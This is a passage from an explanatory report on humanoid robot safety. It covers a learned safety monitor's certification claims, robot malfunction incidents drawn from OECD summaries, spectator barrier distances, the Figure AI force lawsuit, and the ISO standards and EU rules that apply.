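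Sun and colleagues overstate their evidence when they argue that their monitor can meet SIL 2, an industrial safety grade. They cite a stricter setting that detected more than 99% of unsafe moments in simulation, but the figure was lower on the real robot, and the grade depends on the whole safety system, including its hardware. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, say that a monitor trained on data does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

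### Humanoids near the public

Several public incidents show why spectators need to be kept at a distance. The evidence about these incidents is thin, and much of it comes from AI-generated summaries in the OECD's incident database.

| Incident | Reported harm | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| A Unitree H1 lunged at a festival-goer in Tianjin who had held out a hand | No injury | "Programming or sensor error", with no investigation cited |
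| A humanoid hit an elderly spectator at a demonstration in Chengdu | Injury | None given |
| An XPeng humanoid fell on stage in Shenzhen | None described | None given |
| Humanoids lost control and hit barriers before two Beijing events in 2026 | Property damage | "Technical failures" |

The first row comes from OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, the next two from OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*, and the last from OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*. The word "attacks" in the first title suggests intent, which the summary doesn't support. The explanation also looks like a guess, since a programming error and a sensor error are different faults.

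Organisers can choose a safe distance without knowing why a robot might fail. Suppose a robot 1.8 metres tall walks towards the crowd at 1 metre per second and takes 1.1 seconds to stop. It could travel 1.1 metres and then fall forward another 1.8, so a barrier should keep spectators at least 2.9 metres away. If the stop command might fail, the barrier also has to be strong enough to hold the robot. A spectator who shakes the robot's hand is within its reach, so distance can't protect them. The handshake is safe only if the robot's force and speed are low enough and it can't fall on the person.

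### The Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit against the US company Figure AI also concerns how much force a humanoid can exert. According to the OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks*, a former engineer claims that the company fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure told CNBC in November 2025 that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

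Neither side's claims establish how dangerous the robots are. An independent laboratory could answer that question, whatever the reason for the dismissal, by measuring the robots' impact forces and publishing the results. Many industrial robots are strong enough to injure someone, so the danger depends on whether anything reliably prevents the robot from using that strength near people.

### Standards and law

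ISO 10218:2025 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Together with ISO/TS 15066, it sets out four ways for people and robots to work in the same space:

- The robot stops while a person is in its work area.
- A person guides the robot by hand.
- The robot adjusts its speed and distance to the people nearby.
- The robot's power and force stay below harmful levels.

Ding and colleagues point out that these methods assume a stopped or unpowered robot is safe, so they don't fully cover a humanoid that has to keep balancing. In August 2026, they wrote that no dedicated standard for industrial humanoids existed yet. ISO is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until it is published, manufacturers have to adapt standards written for other machines. Research may not be helping enough, since Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering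 for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity.

Standards are usually voluntary, but the EU Machinery Regulation is law. It was adopted in 2023 and, as later corrected, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess systems that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. This rule could cover a learned monitor that decides when to stop a robot, but might not cover a learned policy that only performs the robot's tasks while a fixed-rule layer handles safety. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the safety layer simple and separate.
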